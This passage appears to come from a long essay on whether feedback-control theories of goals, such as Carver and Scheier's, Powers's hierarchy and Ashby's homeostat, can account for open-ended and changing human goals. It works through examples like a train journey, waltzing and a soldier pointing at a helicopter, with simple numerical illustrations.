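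Regev and Wegmann apply this to an association of family doctors that wanted an online system to replace a spreadsheet. Newly graduated doctors spend six years in internships before they can practise, and no internship is specifically for family medicine, so the association's members advise them on which ones to choose. Replacing the spreadsheet is an endpoint goal. But the association wanted the system to help maintain the number of family doctors in its region, their expertise and their standing with politicians and other doctors, and none of these goals has an endpoint.

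Software designers run into odd questions when they treat aims with no endpoint as things to achieve. Regev and Wegmann give the example of a railway whose stated goal is to "serve more passengers". They ask how many more would be enough, and what the railway would do next if it succeeded.

Norms can also change. The association's previous president had reserved internships for future family doctors, which took a lot of work and still did not guarantee everyone a place. The new president stopped doing this and concentrated on making the members' advice consistent. In the terms used here, this was goal replacement, because the president began to monitor something different. The association was still an association of family doctors. Regev and Wegmann argue that organisations survive by changing some norms in a controlled way while keeping enough others to stay recognisable.

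Vickers is closer to the feedback view than this might suggest. His central idea, the *appreciative system*, extends the thermostat model to people. A person makes a *reality judgment* by singling out part of what is going on, a *value judgment* by comparing it with a norm, and an *action judgment* by deciding what to do about any difference. The norm plays the same role as a reference value, and a defender of feedback could accept most of this scheme.

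The main difference from the thermostat is that the three judgments depend on each other. Turning a thermostat's dial does not affect what its sensor measures, but a president who starts to care about consistent advice will probably start to notice existing contradictions between advisers. If Vickers is right, a person's reference values and perceptions change together, and a model that varies one while holding the other fixed will be incomplete.

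### Goals that emerge from experience

Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura mainly object that feedback theorists take goals for granted. They write that goals enter Carver and Scheier's model as a "deus ex machina". They accept that a theory cannot cover everything, but they think this omission distorts the rest of the theory.

Their own account begins with infants, who act before they have goals. A baby's random movements bring its mouth to the breast, and feeding feels good. After several repetitions, the baby has a dim idea of what to look for when it is hungry. Only then does it make sense to say that it has the goal of reaching the nipple.

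They think that adults work in much the same way, so they redraw the feedback loop with present experience replacing the sensed quantity and past experience replacing the reference value. A person compares how things feel now with how other things have felt. The goal then becomes to keep the present experience going if it is better, or to change it for one of the alternatives if it is worse.

They give no formula for combining past experiences, but a simple average shows what such a loop would do. Suppose a boy rates three ordinary afternoons 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, so his standard is 5. Then a friend shows him some chemistry, and he rates that afternoon 9. That is 4 above his standard, so he wants to do it again. It also raises his average to 6, so an afternoon rated 5, once typical, now falls short. The experience gave him a new goal and raised his standard without anyone resetting it.

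This loop differs from a thermostat in another way. A thermostat with a reference value of 5 would bring a room at 9 back down to 5, but the boy tries to stay at 9. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura's loop uses the comparison to choose what to aim for, not to pull experience back towards its past average. It therefore drops the rule that the system always acts to reduce the difference.

Most of their evidence comes from interviews. The chemist Linus Pauling told Csikszentmihalyi that he had never sat down to decide what to do with his life. He collected insects at eleven and minerals at twelve, and at thirteen became excited about how chemists could turn some substances into others. A writer whose childhood home was unhappy fell in love with music because it was abstract and had nothing to do with "all the mess around me". A social activist had taken up her parents' causes as a child. During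 the Vietnam War she came to believe that the country's problems went much deeper than her parents had thought, which distressed her badly. She then found satisfaction in grassroots work for radical change.

These stories show that people can acquire goals they could not have named beforehand. They are weaker evidence about how this happens, because eminent people looking back over decades may remember the steps that led somewhere and forget the rest. One could also describe Pauling's interests in insects, minerals and chemicals as three ways of satisfying one steady curiosity, since he said that he just went ahead doing what he liked.

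Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura describe behaviour in early life as regulated by an intent to make experience as good as possible, and they extend the same principle to adults. Their theory therefore also has a permanent aim, which people's changing goals serve.

Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura's account also fits some goals better than others. They estimate that people spend only about a third of their waking hours doing what they want to do, and the rest doing things they feel obliged to do or do for lack of an alternative. A man who looks after a difficult relative because he promised to has a goal that may never have been associated with a pleasant experience. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura say that a self built on goals chosen for reasons other than positive feeling is inauthentic, but that judgement does not explain where the man's goal came from.

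### Pask on setting a goal and on goals that say too little

Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who built early adaptive teaching machines, argued from within cybernetics that goals can change. In *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969), he proposed extending the word "goal" from systems that seek goals to systems that also set them. He calls a device such as a thermostat "taciturn" because an observer has to work out its goal by watching it. He calls people "language-oriented" because someone can ask them to adopt a goal, and they can describe their goals and suggest others.

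In a typical psychology experiment, participants agree to press a button when a light comes on and then do so for half an hour. They look very much like goal-seeking machines, partly because they set themselves the goal of doing what the experimenter asked. An experimenter who records only the button presses will miss that the participants set this goal themselves.

Pask's *The Architectural Relevance of Cybernetics* (1969) adds that the goal of a design is nearly always underspecified. A family that asks an architect for a house that suits them has ruled out a warehouse, but may not yet know whether light, quiet or the distance from the kitchen to the garden will matter. The architect therefore has neither a reference value nor a sensed value from which to work out an error. By contrast, a thermostat that accepts anything between 19°C and 21°C has an exact range and a sensor that measures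 the right variable.

Pask had already explored this with Musicolour, a machine he built with Robin McKinnon-Wood in the 1950s. It turned a musician's playing into coloured lights but responded less and less to any repeated pattern, so the musician had to try something else to bring the lights back. The performers had no target display to reproduce, and found out what they wanted from the lights as they played.

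Later writers on design agree that a single loop is too simple. *Cybernetics and Design* (2021) accepts it as a useful first approximation, since designers try things, find errors and try again, and perhaps converge on a goal. But it also calls the loop a "gross simplification", because even simple design problems involve several levels of structure and meaning. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber went further in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), arguing that planners dealing with problems such as urban poverty cannot state the problem fully before they start to solve it. They also argued that such problems provide no criterion for deciding when the work is finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

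A defender of feedback could reply that the family must have had a standard all along, because they rejected the first drawing for being too dark, and that the drawing only revealed it. Pask's side would say that the drawing helped create the standard. The two views are hard to tell apart from one case, but they imply different results across many cases. If an architect showed similar families the same drawings in different orders and the families ended up wanting different houses, it would be hard to maintain that the drawings had only revealed what each family wanted from the start.

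### The missile and its target

People sometimes summarise these criticisms by contrasting a missile, which has a static target, with human beings, whose goals change. Missiles are a natural example because, as *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts, Wiener took over the word "teleology" for a mechanism designed partly to steer them.

It is much less clear which critic first drew the contrast. Jonas objects that a machine's goal belongs to somebody else, not that the goal is fixed. Locke says that people can change their goals, but his usual example of a machine is a thermostat, not a missile. Klein (1991), who defends control theory, comes closest. In *Control Theory and Understanding Motivated Behavior*, a reply to Locke, Klein says that mechanical systems exist to achieve a particular goal, whereas people have "multiple flexible goals", but does not mention missiles either.

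A missile chasing a plane is a poor example of a changing goal, because its goal of closing the distance to zero stays the same throughout. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville uses it to illustrate a moving goal, in contrast to a yacht heading for a stationary buoy. Even a heat-seeking missile that turns aside to follow a decoy flare has not changed its goal, since it is still steering towards a source of heat and the flare is a stronger one.

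A critic can contrast people with missiles by pointing out that people change which relation they are trying to bring about, and can do so without anyone rebuilding them. Having a moving target does not distinguish people from missiles, because a missile's target can move too.

### What each objection asks of a reply

To answer the objection about activities done for their own sake, a control theorist needs a reference value that people can meet during the activity and a loop that keeps acting when the error is zero. Pointing out that a thermostat never finishes is not enough, because its heater turns off when there is no error to correct, whereas dancers keep dancing.

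The reply also has to account for the difference between a couple who waltz for pleasure and a professional who waltzes with customers for a fee. All three may keep perfect time, so a reference value for keeping time would describe them equally well. The difference must be elsewhere in the model, perhaps in whatever leads them to dance. The offer of a shortcut suggests where to look, since the professional would presumably take the fee without dancing.

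The objection that goals change needs a different answer. A reference value for keeping time in a waltz does not explain why the couple switch to a tango. A control theorist has to explain where new reference values come from when no outside operator sets them. Locke and the psychologist Albert Bandura press this point by arguing that people deliberately create discrepancies for themselves. The theorist also has to explain how one goal replaces another. Pauling moved from insects to chemistry because he began to pay attention to different things, not because he adjusted a number. The theorist must also describe what guides the family and the architect before they have anything definite to compare a drawing with.

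A theory that allows open-ended and changing goals needs some limit on them. If a theorist can suppose that the goal has changed whenever someone's behaviour stops fitting the old one, then even a man wandering at random counts as having a goal that changes at every step.

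## The reply that a loop can follow a process or a moving reference

Carver, Scheier and colleagues argue that some reference values in feedback loops are static and others are dynamic, meaning that the wanted value changes as the activity goes on. Feedback models seem suited only to steady states partly because the usual example is a thermostat, whose dial may stay at 20°C all winter. One of Carver and colleagues' examples of a dynamic value is a holiday trip across Europe, where the goal is to travel the whole changing course of the trip, not just to arrive at the end. The loop works the same way as with a static value, but on the ninth day it compares the traveller's situation with what the ninth day should be like.

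Carver and Scheier (2012) have some sympathy with the critics on this point. In *Control Processes and Affect*, they quote a novel in which a character realises that "it was the going itself, not the arriving, for which he cared".

Their other example, raising children to be good citizens, is harder to classify. The reference value is dynamic, because what parents want from a child changes every year. But it can still lead towards an endpoint, because a good citizen is also a result. Parents who enjoyed raising a child who grew up to be dishonest would be unlikely to feel that they had achieved their goal.

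Heylighen and Joslyn make the point more generally in Principia Cybernetica Web. Control resists every departure from a preferred state, which makes it look conservative. When that state is a rate of increase, or a certain distance from something that is moving, resisting departures requires constant change. In Cziko's *The Things We Do*, for example, the cruise control's goal is a speed, so a car holding 65 miles per hour keeps changing position while the goal is met.

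### One trip, four reference values

Suppose a woman has thirty days to travel by train from Lisbon to Istanbul, and her route is 4,500 kilometres long. Being in Istanbul is an endpoint goal. A control theorist could write the process goal of travelling there in at least four ways, and the traveller might well have all four versions of the goal at once.

| Form of reference | On this trip | What counts as an error |
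|---|---|---|
| Band | Spend between €80 and €120 a day | A day that costs €130 |
| Rate | Cover 150 km a day | A day on which she covers 120 km |
| Time-varying path | Be at km 150 after day 1, km 300 after day 2, and so on | Being at km 1,200 after day 9 |
| Pattern | Never spend two days running in big cities | A second city day in a row |

The band is the simplest, and works like a thermostat's acceptable range. There is no error within the band, so on most days her budget doesn't affect what she does.

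While the trains run, she travels the same way whether she is controlling her rate or her position along a path. Then a strike strands her for two days. If she is controlling her rate, she goes back to covering 150 kilometres a day and reaches Istanbul two days late. If she is controlling her position, she is now 300 kilometres behind and has to catch up. If she adds half the shortfall to each day's usual distance, she covers 300 kilometres the next day, then 225, then about 188.

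To follow this pattern, a loop has to sense more than her present location, because whether she is breaking the rule also depends on where she was yesterday. Similarly, whether a waltz step is right depends on the step before it.

These references also explain how someone can reject a shortcut. A flight to Istanbul on the first day would achieve the endpoint goal at once, and the budget and the rule about cities might not exclude it. But it would put her 4,350 kilometres ahead of her path and at thirty times her intended rate, so a loop controlling either her position or her rate would have a very large error. The model can therefore represent the difference between wanting to be in Istanbul and wanting to travel there. It does not represent her reason for wanting to travel there, since a journalist whose editor had ordered the trip could have exactly the same references.

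Each day's position on the path differs from an endpoint, although a critic could object that the path is only a row of endpoints. Reaching an endpoint completes the goal, whenever it happens. Kilometre 300 is the right position after day 2 but not after day 9, and being there on time does not complete the goal.

### How well a simple loop keeps up

The loop from the thermostat example can show how hard it is to follow a moving reference. As before, it corrects a fraction k of the error at each step, with k = 0.5. Now let the reference rise by a fixed amount v at each step, and write e(t) for the error at step t:

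e(t+1) = (1 − k)e(t) + v

The correction removes part of the old error, and meanwhile the reference moves on. With v = 1 and everything starting at zero, the first steps are:

| Step | Reference | Sensed value | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.125 | 1.875 | 0.9375 |

The error stops growing when the correction, k times the error, equals v. From then on the sensed value rises as fast as the reference but trails it by a constant v/k, which here is 2.

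A gap of 2 also developed in the cold room, because a reference that rises by one degree per step and a room that loses one degree per step give the same equation for the error.

If the rate is known in advance, adding it to the output removes the lag:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k[r(t) − p(t)] + v

The error then halves at each step, from 2 to 1 to 0.5, as it did with a constant reference. But the added figure has to be accurate. Adding 0.9 when the true rate is 1 leaves a permanent lag of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

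The simple loop cannot follow some references. One example is a reference that flips between +1 and −1 at every step, a crude model of a dancer who must shift weight from one foot to the other on each beat. The sensed value settles into alternating between −1/3 and +1/3, always with the opposite sign to the reference. When the reference is +1, the sensed value is −1/3, so the error is 4/3. A correction of 2/3 brings the sensed value up to +1/3, but by then the reference is −1. Staying at zero would give an error of only 1.

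Raising the gain makes this worse. The size of the error is 2/(2 − k), so with k = 1 it is 2, because the sensed value always reaches the reference's previous value. With the steadily rising reference, though, raising the gain from 0.5 to 1 would halve the lag. The original loop would also cope well with slower flipping. If the reference held each value for ten steps, an error of 2 would fall below 0.01 in eight.

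Carver and Scheier are right that a reference value can move, but a loop that works for a static reference may be useless for a moving one.

### The internal model principle

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states the principle informally: a good controller includes a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. Feedback alone can reduce the tracking error, but only with high gain. Adding a model of the reference's source can eliminate the error with moderate gain, even if other parts of the system vary somewhat.

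*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) explains that the "model" for a constant reference is just an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of past errors. The total stops changing when the error reaches zero, so it is then constant, like the reference.

The same device can estimate the rate of a rising reference from accumulated errors, so the rate doesn't have to be supplied. A running estimate, m, takes the place of the known rate v in the last equation. It starts at zero and grows by a tenth of the error at each step. If the true rate is 1 and the loop begins 2 behind, the lag falls below 0.1 after nine steps, and m slightly overshoots 1 before settling on it.

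This largely explains how a couple who are waltzing perfectly can keep dancing. Once the estimate has settled, the loop has no error to remove, but the sensed value still rises by one at every step because the estimate now produces the movement. Wonham's formal definition of error feedback includes the condition that outside signals drive the controller only when the system departs from its target. Otherwise the controller runs by itself. An online explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, says that this at first looks like the opposite of feedback, since the controller ignores its surroundings when there is no error. But the error is the only thing the controller receives from outside, and in this case it is zero.

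Wonham compares the principle with Mark Twain's training as a Mississippi river pilot. Twain's teacher told him to learn the river well enough to steer by "the shape that's in your head" rather than the one before his eyes. Dancers similarly have to keep the rhythm themselves and use what they hear to correct any drift, because they would always be late if they waited to hear each beat before moving.

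The principle does not prove that dancers work like this, because it rests on strong assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets them out. One is that the controller succeeds, meaning that the system eventually reaches its target states and stays in them wherever it starts. The theorem therefore describes what a perfect tracker must contain, and imperfect dancers might manage with less. Another assumption is that the environment runs by itself and receives nothing from the controller. This holds for a band that ignores the dancers, but not for a dancing partner, because each partner adjusts to the other. Baltieri and colleagues also find one of the standard assumptions rather hard to motivate.

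Their version defines a moving reference exactly. They define the target as a set of pairs, each combining a state of the environment with a state of whatever the controller acts on. Having the left foot forward can then be right on one beat and wrong on the next, even though the set of pairs never changes.

Using an internal model also has drawbacks. Wonham notes that perfect tracking requires extra machinery specific to the signals being tracked, so a controller built for a waltz would not suit a tango. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) adds that, historically, making controllers adaptive has made them less robust. As a compromise, it proposes internal models that get discrete events right instead of reproducing exact trajectories. This seems to describe dancing well, since a foot has to land on the beat but can take a slightly different path each time. It also fits the traveller,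 who has to catch her trains but can otherwise wander.

### What the missile contrast gets wrong

The contrast between people and missiles with static targets looks even weaker once lag is considered. A missile that only corrected towards the aircraft's present position could trail it indefinitely, as the simple loop trails a rising reference. Many homing missiles instead follow a rule called proportional navigation. The missile turns whenever the direction to its target shifts and flies straight while that direction stays constant, because two moving objects collide if the bearing between them holds steady while the distance shrinks. From moment to moment, the missile controls the rate at which the line to the target rotates, and the reference value for that rate is zero.

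A camera drone that follows a runner at a distance of ten metres has a moving target and no endpoint to reach, unlike a missile, whose task ends on impact.

The critics have a stronger point about how goals change. An aircraft's autopilot can follow a flight plan in which the desired altitude and heading change every few minutes, but someone decided on all those changes before take-off. The reply about dynamic references covers planned changes like these, as well as changes that come from a moving target, as with the missile and the drone. But suppose the woman on her way to Istanbul likes Lyon so much that she rents a room there and cancels the rest of the trip. Nothing in her path, rate or budget provided for this. Judged by those references, her stay in Lyon is an error that grows by 150 kilometres a day, though she clearly doesn't consider it an error.

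### Carver and Scheier's rate loop

Carver and Scheier also use rates to explain feelings. They propose that a second loop runs alongside the one that guides action. The second loop measures how fast the first is reducing its error and compares that speed with an acceptable one. A person experiences the result as a good feeling if progress is faster than acceptable, a bad one if it is slower, and a neutral one if the speeds match. Because the second loop measures speed rather than distance from the goal, someone can be cheerful while far from a goal or miserable when stuck just short of it.

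Experiments support the basic link, and Phan and Beck's *The Impact of Goal Progress Velocity on Affect While Pursuing Multiple Sequential Goals* takes it as established that rapid progress is pleasant and slow progress unpleasant. According to Carver and Scheier, the kind of feeling depends on whether a person is trying to gain or avoid something. Rapid progress towards an attractive goal brings eagerness or elation, and slow progress brings frustration or sadness. Someone escaping a threat feels relief when the escape goes well and anxiety when it goes badly.

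Bad feelings then lead people to try harder, while good ones let them ease off and attend to another goal. Engineers often pair two loops in a similar way, so that a device responds quickly without overshooting.

The thermostat example shows how much the theory's predictions depend on the acceptable speed. As the room warmed, the errors were 8, 4, 2 and 1, so progress was 4, then 2, then 1. If the acceptable speed stayed at 2 per step, a person who worked like the heater would be pleased at first, then indifferent, then disappointed near the goal. To avoid this, either the acceptable speed must fall as the goal gets closer or the person must work harder towards the end. The theory allows both, so it predicts little about a particular person unless we know what sets their acceptable speed.

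Combining the rate loop with a process goal creates a more serious difficulty. If progress means reducing an error, a couple who waltz in perfect time make no progress, because they have no error to reduce, and the theory implies that they feel neutral at best. One could instead measure progress by how much of the waltz they have completed, but the band sets the pace, so good and bad dancers progress at the same speed. Measuring improvement would explain the pleasure of learning to waltz but not of dancing a waltz the couple mastered years ago.

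Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura's theory has less trouble here. They accept Carver and Scheier's statement that people feel good when a system makes rapid progress in doing what it is organised to do, if the words about rapid progress are deleted. On this view, doing what they set out to do is enough for the couple to feel good. They also suggest that people who often turn their attention to the distant future, for instance to check their rate of progress, may withdraw it from the experience itself. Carver and Scheier could reply that a rate loop need not involve conscious checking. That is a fair answer to the point about attention, but the dancers' progress would still be zero.

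Other theorists use the same comparison but draw a different conclusion about behaviour. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes an agent that compares how fast its prediction errors are shrinking with how fast it expected them to shrink. Faster progress than expected produces positive emotion, as in Carver and Scheier's theory, but it motivates the agent to continue the task. Slower progress than expected can lead it to switch to another task. In Carver and Scheier's theory, people who are ahead ease off and people who are behind try harder, at least until they doubt that they can succeed. Both theories link feelings to the speed of progress, so evidence for this link cannot show which theory is right about effort.

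### Whether "playing well" is a reference value

A tempo of 120 beats per minute is clearly a reference value, because a pianist can hear that the music is going at 110 and speed up. It is less clear whether "playing well" is one. A theorist can label the reference in a diagram "playing well", but that does not explain how a pianist detects a shortfall or knows which way to correct it.

The pianist can have a standard for playing well without being able to describe it, just as a cruise control can hold a speed without being able to describe its setting. But the standard must affect how the pianist plays. In an echoing hall, for example, a pianist with a real standard for clarity will use less pedal or play more slowly, and the result will sound much as it does at home. If nothing the pianist did could count as falling short, "playing well" would only be a label for whatever the pianist played.

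It helps only partly to break the standard down into measurable parts, such as an even tempo and a balance between the hands, and build a loop for each. A slight delay before a chord is sloppy in one bar and expressive in another, and a performance can meet every item on such a list and still be dull.

Many musicians also have no level at which they would be satisfied. Heylighen and Joslyn allow for this by treating a goal, in the most general case, as a gradient that ranks states as better or worse. Control is then a continuing attempt to move up the gradient. This describes ambitious pianists well, but it changes the theory, because a gradient provides no value from which to subtract the present one. Perfect playing can't be the reference, since a loop needs a wanted value that already exists somewhere, and no pianist has perfect playing stored. The pianist only needs to be able to tell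 whether this attempt was better than the last. That is still feedback, but it doesn't need a reference value in the sense that Carver and Scheier equate with a goal.

Keeping time in a waltz clearly involves a reference value, but reducing errors may not be the point of the activity. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, a review based partly on control theory, describes the function of a feedback loop as maintaining conditions in which perception matches the reference, not as generating behaviour. On this reading, the couple are maintaining the experience of moving in time together, and they correct errors for that purpose. This is much closer to what the critics wanted than describing a waltz as a series of repairs.

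It still does not explain why the couple want that experience. A beginner who is always a beat behind is like the loop with the flipping reference, whose error was 4/3 but would have been 1 if it had done nothing. If the beginner cared only about reducing this error, sitting down would be better. But many beginners stay on the dance floor all evening, so something other than this error must keep them there.

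A control theorist can reply that the beginner also has a higher-level goal, such as learning to dance or spending the evening with a friend, and that sitting down would create a larger error at that level. This is plausible, but the explanation then depends on the higher goal. The beginner could also remove every error at once by no longer caring about the beat. Nothing in the lower loop rules this out, because changing the reference value removes an error as completely as changing the step.

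## What sets and changes the reference value

According to control theorists, the loop that keeps a beginner in time with a waltz gets its reference value from elsewhere in the dancer. Their answer to the critics depends on what sets that value.

A person usually sets a machine's reference value by turning a dial. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argues that this has misled psychologists about people, whose reference values come from internal processes that nobody else can adjust directly. Suppose an experimenter asks a volunteer to keep a moving cursor on a mark. The volunteer could instead hold the cursor two centimetres to the left, and the experimenter could only stop and ask again. Like Pask, Powers complains that experimenters settle the target before they record anything, so the volunteer's choice never shows up in the results.

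### One loop sets the reference value of another

In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, Powers (1989) uses the example of a soldier standing at attention to explain how an organism could set its own reference values. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift the soldier's hanging arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves only one degree, the muscles must be opposing the force, which suggests that the soldier is controlling the arm's position.

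Now someone orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a quick shove, but over several seconds it moves steadily as the helicopter flies by. A loop that holds the arm in position should resist slow movements too, so Powers concludes that another loop compares the arm's direction with the helicopter's. That loop's output becomes the reference value of the arm loop instead of going to the muscles. The arm loop then moves the arm because the wanted position has changed.

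In an invented example of the two loops working together, the arm starts at 20 degrees and the helicopter hovers at 60. The arm loop halves its error every tenth of a second. The pointing loop acts once a second and shifts the arm's reference value by half the remaining deviation.

| Second | Deviation from helicopter | New reference for the arm | Arm once it has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40° | 40° | 40° |
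| 2 | 20° | 50° | 50° |
| 3 | 10° | 55° | 55° |

If a shove knocks the arm 8 degrees off, the arm loop cuts the error to a quarter of a degree within half a second, usually before the pointing loop acts again. Suppose the pointing loop corrected the whole deviation each time. If the arm settled between corrections, one correction would point it straight at the helicopter, but if both loops acted at the same moments, the arm would swing more than 40 degrees past the helicopter and back, and never settle. Powers therefore expects higher loops to be slower than the loops they direct.

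In a 1960 paper in the same collection, Powers, Robert Clark and Robert McFarland describe a similar effect that two people can demonstrate for themselves. One person holds out an arm and agrees to swing it down as soon as the other presses on it. Although the press already pushes the arm downward, the arm springs back up before it swings down, and people cannot suppress the upward movement. The paper attributes this to a fast loop, which corrects the push before a slower loop has had time to change the reference value.

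This is good evidence for two speeds of control in an arm, but much weaker evidence that ambitions and moral principles form further levels of the same kind, as the theory requires. The 1960 paper proposed six levels, and *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* reports that Powers's later version had eleven. It illustrates the upper levels with Mary, who lives in San Francisco and learns that her son is ill in New York. She sees herself as a good mother, so she decides to visit him. To do that she needs a ticket, so she has to telephone an airline, which requires pressing the right buttons.

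Unlike buying the ticket, being a good mother is not an endpoint goal. Powers suggests that much, and perhaps all, of what looks like the long pursuit of a goal is really maintaining something at a higher level through a series of changing lower-level goals. This describes Mary well, but it is a poorer description of someone whose great ambition is to stand on top of Everest once, unless we add a further goal that the ambition serves.

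A lower goal can also change abruptly while the goal it serves stays the same. The 1960 paper gives the example of an animal that switches from fighting to fleeing. The animal may have been protecting itself throughout, even though its behaviour seems to an observer to have changed completely.

Sometimes two higher loops require different reference values for the same lower loop. Mary may also want to be a reliable colleague, and her employer needs her in San Francisco. According to the 1960 paper, the lower loop then behaves as if its reference value were a compromise. That value barely responds to circumstances, because the two higher loops use up their output opposing each other. If a friend pushes someone in this conflict towards one of the goals, that person puts less effort into it and more into the other. So a person's goal may stay fixed because of conflict rather than commitment.

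### What sets the top

A soldier raises an arm in order to point, points in order to obey, and obeys for some further reason. Powers admits that each such answer leaves the ultimate source of reference values "pushed up a level". Glanville (1995) argues more generally in *A Ship without a Rudder* that every goal must have a goal of its own. Pask's proposal that some systems set goals as well as seek them raises the same problem, because a system that sets goals needs some basis for preferring one to another.

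No brain has room for an endless series of loops, so the highest loops must have reference values that no other loop sets. The 1960 paper says that these values come from either noise or the random action of a separate system that reorganises the learned loops. This system may make changes at random, but its task is to keep errors in certain "intrinsic" quantities small. In a 1973 article, Powers describes these as biologically important quantities, such as the supply of food and water, and says that an organism inherits reference values for them. An error in one of these quantities drives changes in the organism's learned loops for as long as the error lasts. Powers calls this process *reorganisation*.

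Suppose that company is one of the intrinsic quantities. A lonely student might take up chess, then running, then choral singing, and stop changing hobbies once the choir has relieved the loneliness. The student now cares about singing in tune, which is not one of the inherited quantities. A higher loop that adjusts a lower one explains what this report calls goal revision. Reorganisation can produce loops that control something new, so it explains goal replacement.

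The student does not have to realise any of this. The 1960 paper says that people would have to learn what their own intrinsic state is, if they can, because their learned loops do not contain that information. It also warns against treating any ideal as "sacred and untouchable", because a person who protects an ideal from change will resist the process that might improve it.

Reorganisation also makes the hierarchy less top-down than the soldier example suggests. In the preface to his papers, while discussing why scientists had been so slow to accept control theory, Powers says that a person's overall view of a subject cannot change first and then alter everything beneath it. All the levels have to adjust to each other at the same time, which can take years. This is close to Vickers's view that people's norms and perceptions change together.

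### A machine that changes its own settings

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already built a machine that reorganised itself. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) starts from *essential variables*, the quantities that must stay within limits if an animal is to survive. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does not affect his survival, but if his blood pressure falls from 120 to 30 he will soon die. The essential variables and their limits depend on the species. Ashby defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits.

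An ordinary thermostat does something similar for a room, but only if someone has wired it correctly. If the wires are crossed, it keeps heating a room that is already hot. Ashby wanted a system that would correct its own wiring, a property he called *ultrastability*. Such a system has an ordinary fast loop and a second mechanism that changes the loop's settings only when the essential variables go outside their limits.

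Ashby's machine, the *homeostat*, had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet affected the currents that moved the others. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a rotary switch moved to its next position and changed the strength and direction of the currents reaching that unit. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches had 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the switch positions from a table of random numbers.

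In one experiment Ashby connected a single unit to itself. The unit was stable, and its magnet returned to the centre when he pushed it aside. Then he reversed a connection. The magnet ran away from the centre, the switch moved, and the first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. He compares this with an autopilot whose connections to the wing flaps are the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot would make the plane roll further and further, whereas a homeostat would keep changing its settings until one levelled the plane, provided the plane was high enough to survive the search.

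A rat can acquire a goal in much the same way. In an experiment by O. H. Mowrer that Ashby describes, a rat received electric shocks through a metal floor until it pressed a pedal. At first the rat jumped, squealed and bit the floor, and pressed the pedal only by accident. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. Reaching the pedal had become one of its goals, although success had meant an end to the shocks from the beginning.

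Ashby also explains why such changes can look spontaneous. An observer who could see the machine's magnets but not its switches would see it behave in one regular way for a while and then, for no visible reason, in another, even though the whole machine is deterministic. Similarly, a person who suddenly gives up law for gardening might be responding to something that neither they nor anyone else can see.

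The search is crude because Ashby requires each trial only to differ from the last, not to improve on it. Suppose that half the positions on each switch are suitable and that all the switches must be in suitable positions at once. Four switches would then need 16 random trials on average, and twenty would need about a million. Ashby recognises that ultrastability is not enough for some large systems, and his later chapters deal with systems whose parts can adapt more independently.

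A more basic limitation here is that the homeostat changes only its means, while its goal, a central position for the magnets, stays constant. Ashby therefore adds a section on how a system's aim could vary. In one example, a device always keeps its input between 0 and 10. If its sensor converts an outside quantity a into the input 5a − 20, the device will hold a between 4 and 6. If the sensor changes to deliver 5a + 5, the same device will hold a between −1 and 1. Its internal standard has not changed, but an observer would say that its aim has moved from 5 to 0.

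Changing what a system senses can replace its goal as well as revise it. Ashby describes a mobile device that seeks bright light. With a red filter over its sensor it goes to red places, and with a green filter it goes to green ones. He suggests that sex hormones could affect a mammal just as simply, because a two-position switch can select between two very complicated patterns of behaviour. The earlier question remains, since something has to change the filter or release the hormone.

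### Whether a fixed standard has returned

Both theories end the regress with standards that an organism inherits. These standards are fixed in one sense, but they differ from the final condition in the 1943 essay. Ashby gives the limits for sugar in human blood as about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and a person's blood sugar has to stay between them for life. If the highest goals are all like this, they are maintenance goals and have no endpoint.

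Even basic reference values are not entirely fixed. The body normally keeps its temperature close to 98.6°F, but during a fever it maintains a higher one. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* notes that someone whose fever is rising feels cold and shivers despite already being warmer than usual, as one would expect if their reference value had risen. An infected desert iguana, which cannot generate its own fever, moves closer to a heat lamp. The extra warmth helps it fight the infection, so a temperature that seemed to be a basic standard serves another purpose.

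In *TEVSER*, a theory of how self-regulating systems developed, Pivovarov (2026) argues that we find systems with the earliest regulators because the systems that happened to contain them lasted longer. Those regulators did not aim to preserve anything, so survival was not their goal. Ashby likewise thinks that natural selection could produce an ultrastable organism through a long series of small mutations, each of which improved its chances.

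This is a good answer to the regress. A householder sets a thermostat to 20°C for a purpose, but no one chose the limits for blood sugar. Asking what a goal is for eventually leads to asking how it came about, and the answer can be a history with no goals in it. So Glanville's claim that every goal must have its own goal is too strong, at least for organisms. Glanville adds, however, that an observer decides what counts as a goal, and an observer may still describe evolution as if it were aiming at survival.

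This account is harder to apply to human ambitions than to blood sugar. Ashby himself asks whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, but says that the question is not easily answered and that he is mainly concerned with simpler creatures. Hunger strikers are a clearer difficulty, because they deliberately let an essential variable leave its limits for the sake of a principle. They would hardly accept one possible explanation, that they learned the principle through a process that normally protects such variables but has gone wrong in their case.

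Powers tries to close the gap by lengthening the inherited list. He thinks people's intrinsic reference values probably specify far more than food and water, and he doesn't rule out even "self-actualization", the fulfilment of one's potential. That may be true, but it makes the theory too easy to defend. If a theorist can add an intrinsic quantity whenever people pursue something unexpected, the list explains nothing they do. It would explain more if someone fixed the list in advance and showed that people stop changing their goals when the quantities on it return to normal.

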